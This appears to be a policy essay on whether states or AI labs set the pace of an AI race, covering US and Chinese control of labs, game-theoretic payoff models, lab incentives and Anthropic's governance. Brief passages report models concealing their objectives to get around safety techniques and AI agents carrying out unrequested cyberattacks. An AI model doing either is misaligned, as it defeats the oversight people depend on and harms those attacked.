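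In an R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer argues against outright government ownership and government equity stakes. He thinks officials, rather than competition, would decide which companies and technical approaches get support. He also sees dangers for free speech and prefers broad taxes or general regulation. Readers worried mainly about existential risk may not mind slower AI progress, so they may find the argument that this would hurt innovation less persuasive. It is harder for them to dismiss the danger of giving one government so much power.

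A government takeover of AI labs would also raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the constitution. Sudden restrictions could drive customers towards open-source models, many of them Chinese, that seem less vulnerable to orders from Washington. The government would then have less influence over the AI people use, even if it controlled the American labs.

Nationalisation would also give control to a government that might not aim to be cautious. On the day he announced the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. A lab under his control might develop AI faster than it would on its own, particularly if officials saw China as the main danger. Anyone who supports nationalisation for safety reasons therefore needs a reason to expect the government to be cautious as well as powerful.

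Rasser proposes a middle course in which Congress would create an agency to review the security risks of advanced models, with its own legal authority for emergencies and protection against capture by industry. The agency would apply the same process to every leading developer. When Amazon reported a problem with Fable 5, such an agency could have checked the claim and perhaps imposed a narrower restriction. This would give the state a more reliable veto without owning the labs, but the state would control the pace of development only if Congress extended the agency's powers to training.

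### A veto over products, with little steering of research

The US government did not control American AI labs in 2026 in the sense that race models require. It could shut off a product almost immediately and exclude a company from military work, but it could not make Anthropic accept its terms for using Claude. It left the labs to decide what to train and how quickly, and apart from setting a few deadlines, it left most safety decisions to them too.

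Those who treat states as the players can fairly reply that the government never tried to slow the labs down. The administration wanted rapid progress and most labs were already providing it, so the year's events don't show who would have won a disagreement about pace. The shutdown in June suggests that the government could stop at least some activities if it wanted to.

Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate for slowing the development of advanced AI, yet Amodei signed an accord that did nothing to slow it. The head of a lab wanted more restraint than his government was willing to impose, whereas in models with only states, the usual assumption is that a cautious government would have to restrain reckless labs. Amodei could have slowed his own company down, but he had no power to bind its rivals. The government can therefore obstruct a slowdown by declining to require one.

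Modellers can justifiably assign a high probability to an American lab obeying a legal order to withdraw a product, though the record consists of one order to one company. That record is much weaker evidence that labs would obey a speed limit, because a lab could break one without releasing anything. The June executive order would not help much in detecting violations. It offers the government a look at a model shortly before release, when the lab has already done most of the work that a speed limit would be meant to slow.

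## Who decides in China, and whether its government is racing

The Chinese government has more power over its AI labs than the American government has over American ones, but this doesn't show that Beijing is racing to AGI, as people sometimes assume. A government with full control of its labs could use them mainly to modernise factories, and labs could pursue AGI even if their government had other priorities. A two-state model with China as a player therefore needs assumptions about both whether Beijing can set its labs' pace and how much it would gain from reaching AGI first.

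### How Beijing steers private companies

China's leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, are private or partly private. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to nationalise them because it already has many ways to influence them, an arrangement it calls "state steering". Companies must register their models with regulators, and officials can pass on instructions through Communist Party channels and informal "guidance" without passing a law. State-owned companies are also important customers and partners. The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 provides for the government to buy and lease computing power and for a national system to monitor and allocate it. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes the Chinese approach as "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism".

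Beijing also controls the movement of people and companies. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it began requiring the spouses and children of some executives to get permission too. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. Public rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Beijing also made the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company.

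Travel bans and blocked takeovers keep technology in China, but they don't determine what a lab trains or how quickly. Controls on chips come closer to doing so. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington relaxed its restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports of them to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese labs were short of computing power at the time, so their government probably slowed them down. The American licence order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted the use of models that Anthropic had already trained.

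### What heavy control could cost

The Cairo Review describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but cannot force researchers to come up with good ideas. A lab that answered mainly to officials could lose its best people and work more slowly, even with privileged access to state computing power.

DeepSeek shows what a government could lose by interfering with an AI lab. In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company has no performance targets and lets researchers choose their own projects for about half of their time. He also said he would certainly achieve AGI if he could keep his team stable, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026). Liang was pitching to investors, but a government that wanted AGI quickly would have reason to leave such a team alone.

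Travel restrictions might drive away some of the talent they are meant to keep. Bloomberg's report suggests ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Those who stay may also learn less from colleagues abroad. An analyst in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) says "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning know-how that people carry with them and rarely write down.

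Beijing's control over labs is therefore more useful for slowing them down than for speeding them up. It could deny a lab chips or refuse to register its model, and the lab would have little recourse. The Cairo Review predicts an outright takeover only in unusual circumstances, such as a crisis over Taiwan, an indispensable lab that resists guidance, or evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other aims. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would start with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control of computing power.

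### The argument that China's government is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has made the best-known case against the idea of a race between two states. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in the second half of 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a large state project to build it. In their account, those leaders wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move beyond low-cost exports.

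Chinese plans focus more on applying AI than on developing AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, covers the use of AI in industry, science and public services, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the initiative aims to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and that the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times. On AGI, the plan promises only to "explore development paths" for it. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng contrasts China's pragmatic "AI plus" path with speculative bets on AGI and presents China's approach as a strength.

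Public plans are weak evidence about a secret project, because a government would have no reason to announce one. The distribution of computing power is more informative because it is harder to hide. 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) reports Liang's estimate that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and was trying to catch up with its American rivals using about a twentieth of their computing power. If Beijing were racing to build AGI, it would presumably have given more computing power to the lab most openly devoted to that goal, and would not have limited imports of better chips.

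A government could also have limited those imports because it expected a long race and did not want to depend on American suppliers. The limits are therefore good evidence against a sprint, but they don't rule out a slower attempt to win.

### Chinese labs that do want AGI

Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that achieving it "now appears to be a certainty" and that AI would go on to reach superintelligence (ChinaTalk, 2025). His plan ends with systems that improve themselves (TechNode, 2025). Alibaba was already spending 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu promised to spend more.

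Liang was even more single-minded in the leaked transcript, saying that DeepSeek works only on AGI, that its products are by-products, and that he wants its next model to help develop the one after it. DeepSeek did not officially confirm the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an investor in the company vouched for it to a Chinese business newspaper (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

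Ambitions at other labs have grown too. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of interviews with specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa says that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier. He also thinks these firms see themselves as "fast followers" who can let American labs solve the hard safety and security problems first. Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

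These labs may imagine AGI differently from American labs. Liang expects a gradual change that ends with robots, and the researcher Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists often think human-level intelligence needs experience of the physical world. The labs also have much less money than their American rivals. The four largest American cloud companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. That is roughly nine times what Alibaba plans to spend per year on average.

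This makes a race between labs in both countries more plausible, though it doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about the Chinese government. The government has also invested in DeepSeek. 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, lists a national AI fund among the investors in the company's first outside funding round in June, which raised more than 50 billion yuan. Liang contributed about 20 billion, more than anyone else. State funding for a lab that aims to build AGI suggests that Beijing at least doesn't object to that aim, though the fund may only have wanted a share of a successful company.

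Others believe that Beijing is racing. A commentary for the Lowy Institute says that the American and Chinese governments both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side winning. VandeHei thinks the two countries are pursuing AI supremacy in very different ways, but says they agree that whichever has the most powerful AI will hold power. If Chinese leaders believe that, they have a motive to race, whatever their plans emphasise.

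The newest evidence on official thinking is harder to classify. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China did not worry about such a danger. The article makes it harder to argue that nobody near the top of the Party takes superintelligence seriously. But it gives little support to the idea of a race, because leaders who believed the warning would have a reason to avoid one. It does not call for AI development to slow down, and it may not reflect a change in policy.

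On balance, China's government wants to be a leading AI power but does not appear to be making an all-out push for AGI. Several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, but with far less computing power than their American rivals.

### Whether American companies sold Washington the race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies spread the story of a race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. The article includes these examples:

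- In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later decided that this was just "a sales pitch".
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
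- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- OpenAI's suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal.

The story also appears to have influenced policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributes the federal government's lack of interest in regulating AI to the aim of beating China.

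This is strong evidence that companies used the story to get what they wanted, but much weaker evidence that they invented it or that Washington would have acted differently without them. American worries grew in 2017 after China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Politicians in both parties have also made the argument. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University and deputy director of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says three American administrations have shared the premise that China is their most important rival in AI.

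Companies have also cited the race to support conflicting policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the US lead, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that in the week of the Beijing summit in May 2026, Anthropic repeated its call for stricter controls, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a system of global governance that could include China. The industry did not persuade Washington to adopt a single agenda, but lobbyists can use the race to argue for almost any policy.

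Some influential supporters of the race story had no AI products to sell. An article in Transformer traces part of the Biden administration's thinking to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, had links to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not wholly independent of the industry. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his account.

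A company's claim may be true even if the company has a motive for making it. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project appears to have had little evidence behind it, but DeepSeek is openly pursuing AGI in 2026. The US Commerce Department estimated in May that DeepSeek's leading model was about eight months behind the best American ones.

### How the story could make itself true

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They describe how American investment and restrictions made in the name of a race could look aggressive to China, whose response would then seem to justify them. This is the security dilemma applied to AI. American progress also helps Chinese labs directly. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, rivals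 learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own four months later.

Both countries show signs of this process. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override national security, while American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. In the first line of its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration says the United States is in a race for "global dominance". After the plan was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that it had made life harder for those in China who favour safety guardrails.

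The RAND model shows how a mistaken belief could start a race. Suppose the shared cost of acceleration, c, is 3 and a slower country has a 25% chance of finishing first against a faster one. The United States values coming first at 10 and second at 2. China mainly wants to use AI across its economy, so it minds less about the order and values coming first at 6 and second at 4. The payoffs are then:

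| What happens | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 5 |
| It accelerates alone | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both accelerate | 3 | 2 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 1 | 1.5 |

Both countries would be best off with mutual restraint. China would choose restraint if it thought American restraint was at least 17% likely, but the United States would need to think Chinese restraint was at least 67% likely. If American officials believe the race story and put the chance of Chinese restraint at only 50%, they do better to accelerate, with an expected payoff of 4 instead of 3.5. China then does better to accelerate too, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1.5. The officials see China racing and conclude that they were right, although China would have held back if the United States had.

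Better information about China could prevent this race, but not in every case. If c is 1, the United States does better to accelerate even when it is certain that China will not. China still accelerates in response, although it never wanted a race. Evidence that Beijing is not racing is therefore most useful when American leaders would prefer mutual restraint to being ahead.

### What Chinese control adds to a two-state model

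Beijing's power over its labs affects whether a promise of restraint would be kept. Suppose American officials are 80% confident that China's government sincerely wants to slow down. If there is a 90% chance that Chinese labs would obey, the chance of Chinese restraint is 72%, above the 67% that the United States needs. If there is only an 80% chance that they would obey, the chance of restraint falls to 64%, and the United States does better to accelerate. Strong control can therefore make an agreement possible, and given the evidence from chips and travel, it is more reasonable to assume that Chinese labs would obey their government than that American labs would.

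The same control would make it easier for Beijing to cheat. It could tell a lab to continue in secret, and employees who objected might be unable to leave the country or speak publicly. In Putnam's terms, this control makes involuntary defection less likely but voluntary defection harder to detect. American negotiators would have less reason to worry that a lab like DeepSeek would disobey Beijing, and more reason to insist on verification.

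A two-state model fits China best when the question is whether Beijing could stop its labs. It explains the labs' current speed less well, because much of the drive towards AGI comes from people such as Liang and Wu. A modeller who treats that speed as Beijing's choice would overestimate how much Beijing wants to win, and might then recommend speeding up, which would give Beijing a reason to race.

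## How the motives and powers of states and labs differ

Labs and states want different things from AI and stand to lose different amounts if it goes wrong. Much of the public evidence about labs comes from Anthropic, because it had to describe its aims and governance to investors before selling shares in November 2026. Other labs may be less worried about catastrophe, or less willing to write about it.

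### What labs want

Labs want profit, and they need investors to keep funding their growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing for its share sale, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. A company in that position needs its revenue to grow quickly. Google could fund a slowdown from its advertising business, but Anthropic might struggle to, so two labs that agree about the danger could still disagree about how long a pause they can afford.

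Labs also want to be first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If each model speeds up work on the next, a small lead can grow. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash".

Some founders have aims beyond money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this duty could make some investors value the shares less. Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the founders have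 also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, though they will still have more to give if the company wins.

Some evidence suggests that labs will give up commercial gains for these aims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September 2026 that his company would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not free it from investors' expectations.

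Concern for safety can even be a reason to race. Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Amodei now says a company that is behind can still influence its rivals, though less strongly, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

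Suppose a lab cares only about preventing a catastrophe. It thinks its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing one and its rival's AI a 20% chance. If one of them is certain to build AGI and each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15%. Now suppose that cutting corners on safety would raise the lab's chance of winning to 75%. The overall risk then falls as long as the risk from the lab's own AI stays below 13.3%, so the lab has an unselfish reason to go faster. Its rival may also believe that it is the safer lab, in which case both speed up even though at least one of them is wrong.

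### What states want

Modellers usually say that states want survival, prosperity and a high rank among states. American policy documents mention all three in some form. The White House's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* describes AI as a technology that will define economic growth, national security and global competitiveness for decades. The full title of its *2025 AI Action Plan* begins with "Winning the Race".

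The government's actions are better evidence of how it ranks these aims. The administration that published the plan also relaxed restrictions on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. A government that thought losing the race would threaten its country's survival would be unlikely to let its rival buy them. Some supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, but selling for that reason still puts prosperity and influence ahead of denying China computing power. A model that gives the United States an enormous payoff for winning therefore fits the government's slogans better than its trade policy.

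China may put less value on being first, since its plans emphasise applying AI. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their model uses a single payoff for the benefits of both developing AGI and spreading its use.

Leaders also have personal interests, such as winning the next election. Donald Trump cannot run again, but Basu reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A leader who wants to be remembered for winning the AI race may be as impatient as one seeking re-election.

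### How much of a disaster each counts as its own

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, much like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which lose only their future profits. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). By that measure, a disaster that killed 1% of Americans, or about 3.4 million people, would cost $34 trillion. The shareholders of a company worth $2 trillion could lose at most 6% of that.

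Insurance normally makes a company pay for more of the risk it creates, because riskier companies pay higher premiums. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Such filings exist to inform investors, so this focus is weak evidence of what the company's managers care about. Managers have families and would themselves die in an extinction, so they may care about much more of a disaster's harm than shareholders' financial losses.

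A government has reason to count the deaths of all its citizens, so its stake is much larger than a company's. But about 96% of people live outside the United States, and an American government may give their deaths little weight. Abraham and colleagues mention that one country may also be better than another at shifting the risks of unaligned AGI onto others. Human extinction would also mean the loss of all future generations, who have no vote in any country. A state that counts its own losses in full may therefore count only a small part of what matters for existential security.

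### How far ahead each looks, and how many rivals it has

Fudenberg and Koh find that patience, meaning a lower discount rate on future profits, favours pacing over racing. A loss of 100 in ten years counts as 74 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, but as only 25 at 15%.

The people in charge of a lab may expect to stay longer than the people in charge of a government, so labs could be more patient than states even though countries usually outlive companies. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single special share, and Mowshowitz expects them to run the company more or less indefinitely, while Trump's term ends in January 2029. But a long horizon would do little to make the founders patient if they think that a slow year would put them permanently behind.

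A lab also has more rivals than a state does. Anthropic competes with at least six large American companies and several Chinese ones, whereas the US government has one main rival. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 80% for a state with one rival but only 26% for a lab with six. This gives labs a reason to race that is separate from the effect of a larger field on how much each firm spends on safety.

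### The RAND inequality with different players

In the RAND model, a player facing a rival that shows restraint does better to accelerate if the gain from racing, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c. If A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 10, the gain is 2, which is less than c.

To compare players that count different amounts of the cost, let k be the share of c that a player counts as its own. The condition becomes (0.5 − x)(A − B) > kc. The share k is an addition to the RAND model, in which both players bear the whole of c, and all the numbers are illustrative. In each row below, the player faces a rival with the same payoffs:

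| Player | A | k | Gain from racing | Cost counted | Type of game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State that bears the full cost | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Coordination game |
| Lab that counts a tenth of the cost | 10 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| State that puts a very high value on winning | 50 | 1 | 12 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Lab whose rivals soon catch up | 5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1 | Coordination game |

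The choice of player therefore does not by itself determine whether a model's conclusions are hopeful or bleak. With A at 10, a lab is in a coordination game if it counts more than a fifth of the cost. A state that counts all of it is in a prisoner's dilemma if it values winning at more than 42. The last row is realistic if rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, because winning is then worth less. An analyst who concludes that states can cooperate and labs cannot, or the reverse, needs evidence for these numbers.

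The share of the harm that a player bears matters only if its rival holds back, because once the rival accelerates, the player bears the same harm whether or not it accelerates too. Tan makes a similar point in *The Suicide Region*. A law that made labs liable for more of the harm they cause could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but both labs racing would still be an equilibrium. Tan also argues that a player that sees coming second as infinitely bad will abandon safety measures to go as fast as possible. A state that expects a rival to dominate it is probably more prone to that fear than a company, whose owners can lose only their investment.

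A government and a lab in the same country can also be in different games. If their foreign counterparts hold back, the state in the first row does better to hold back too, while the lab in the second row does better to accelerate. Which of them gets its way then depends on their powers.

### What each can do

The table compares six powers, with evidence for each entry:

| Power | States | Labs |
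| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding the models | Weak. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models after a warning from Amazon that officials had no trusted way to check. | Better but incomplete. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", as Nolan reports. |
| Building them | Mostly indirect. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models and had OpenAI and xAI as alternatives. | Strong. Companies train the leading American models, and Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. |
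| Compelling others | Strong at home, weak abroad. Washington's licence order led Anthropic to switch off two models, but Washington needs Beijing's cooperation to slow Chinese labs. | Very weak. Amodei hopes to influence other labs by example and wants legislation to bind them. |
| Binding oneself | Uneven. A state can pass laws and sign treaties, but the Commerce Department imposed its licence ten days after the president had rejected licensing. | Partial. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators in, but no law makes it keep them. |
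| Detecting cheating | Mixed. States have intelligence agencies, but the United States badly overestimated Soviet missile numbers until 1961. | Weak. A lab can keep a new model hidden from its rivals until release. |
| Surviving a change of leader | The state's powers survive, but its policies may not. Trump revoked Biden's rules on reporting safety tests. | Largely untested. Mowshowitz expects a trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. |

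Labs know more about AI than governments do, but their advantage may be shrinking, because a lab that can't trust its own tests has less to tell a government that asks for its judgement. According to Nolan, Anthropic says that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and warns that misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives.

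Anthropic's trust shows how hard it is for a company to bind itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees who have no financial stake in the company's performance and are meant to protect its mission. The directors it selects are supposed to form a majority of the board, but Ortutay explains that the trust directly elects only three of the seven. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

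The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. It may still be a useful check, but other labs would be unwise to count on it to make Anthropic keep a promise to slow down if the company's leaders change their minds.

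Outside evaluators could help with both detection and commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes giving them ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Unlike a bank, a lab that has volunteered could send its evaluators away when their questions become inconvenient, unless a law or contract prevents it.

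The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it would do little to detect cheating, because a government breaking an agreement would not report itself.

### Whether answering to citizens makes states cautious

People who want states in charge often argue that governments will be more cautious than companies because they answer for their citizens' lives. The American response to Covid-19 gives this some support. Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for 20 years. A government that valued lives as it usually does when setting AI policy would have reason to spend heavily on safety, even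 if it thought a catastrophe unlikely.

American voters also seem to want caution. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. In another poll, from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity. Yet the Trump administration has set no limit on the speed of AI development.

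Several things may explain this gap. People who think AI is moving too fast may still vote on prices or immigration. Covid was already killing people when governments acted, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. A smaller AI disaster might make governments more cautious, but they could not learn from one that ended in extinction.

Citizens also expect protection from foreign rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) conjectures that officials in a future race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. By the valuation Jones uses, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $1 million per person, so officials who accepted such a risk would be placing a very high value on staying ahead.

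Governments have a stronger reason than companies to take the harm from a catastrophe into account, but they will not necessarily be more cautious. In the RAND example, the state that values winning at 50 takes all of the harm into account and still races. Voters can push a government towards caution only if they care enough about AI to punish the government for racing, and American voters have not yet done so.

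### Whether understanding the risk makes labs cautious

Others expect labs to be more careful because they know the most about the danger. Amodei's change of mind is one example. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By September 2026 he had decided it was necessary, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. The heads of several rival labs soon supported his call to slow down, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

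Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made this proposal. A slowdown that kept every company in its place would suit the leader, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage". His concern can still be sincere, as Karpf allows, but a lab that was behind might have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Knowing more about a risk also doesn't make a lab bear more of it. In the RAND example, better information can change the lab's estimate of c, but the lab still bears only a tenth of the cost. If it learned that c was 15 instead of 10, its own share would be 1.5, which is still less than the 2 it gains from racing. Restraint would become the best reply to restraint only if c exceeded 20. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, and its business plan depends on using AI to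 improve AI, the same practice that worries its chief executive.

Labs may also understand some risks much better than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make AI companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds that they neglect research into rare catastrophes, citing reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers quickly complain about a model that deletes their files, but companies get no such complaints about a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

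Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. In the game of building and pausing, someone who thinks the risk is 25% would prefer building alone to a mutual pause only if the benefit of winning were at least a third as large as the harm of doom. Amodei expects enormous benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He also rejects a fixed probability because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

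Someone who believed the danger was unmanageable would probably not have founded or joined a lab. People at labs, who have the best access to the evidence, are therefore more likely than outsiders to have started out thinking the danger was manageable. They may be right, but a government that relies on them to estimate the risk should allow for this selection effect.

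## Security arguments that need states in command: winning first, deterrence and a treaty

Governments could try to win an AI race, deter each other from finishing it, or agree to stop. Each strategy has influential supporters, and each assumes somewhere in its argument that a state can set the pace of AI development within its borders. If labs set the pace instead, some parts of each strategy fail, while other parts work about as well as before.

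### Winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for winning in *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* starts with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

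He thinks China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it could slow down for six months at the most dangerous point, do more safety research and still finish well ahead. A two-month lead would not allow that. Once China could see that it was going to lose, Washington could offer it a deal in which China would accept safety rules, and the United States would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. This is why he thinks an American victory would protect everybody, not only Americans.

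Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Even if the United States stays ahead, the plan works only if someone can decide to use the country's lead for safety.

### Whether a lab's lead is a nation's lead

Suppose the best American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of China, in line with the Commerce Department's estimate for DeepSeek. If it pauses for four months to work on safety, the rival overtakes it halfway through. The United States is still six months ahead of China, but its most advanced AI has had no extra safety work. For the United States to use four months of its lead for safety work, every American lab less than four months behind the leader would have to hold back too.

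Aschenbrenner recognises this problem in *IV. The Project*, where he writes that Western labs would need to coordinate to use up any of the lead and fears that competition would push them to race instead. His solution is a government project, which he expects by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, their core researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. His argument only requires the United States to be a single player by the time the most dangerous period begins.

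His evidence is that governments can act very quickly after a very slow start. In early 2020, American officials played down Covid-19, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. The shift took longer with the atomic bomb. In the first years of the effort, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months before the full programme began in December 1941.

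A delay of that length could matter more with AI. Aschenbrenner warns that if the government steps in only at the very end, China may already have stolen the most important models. By December 2026, the US government had a voluntary accord with the labs but no project of the kind he describes. His deadline has not passed, but until such a project exists, nobody can use the American lead as he proposes.

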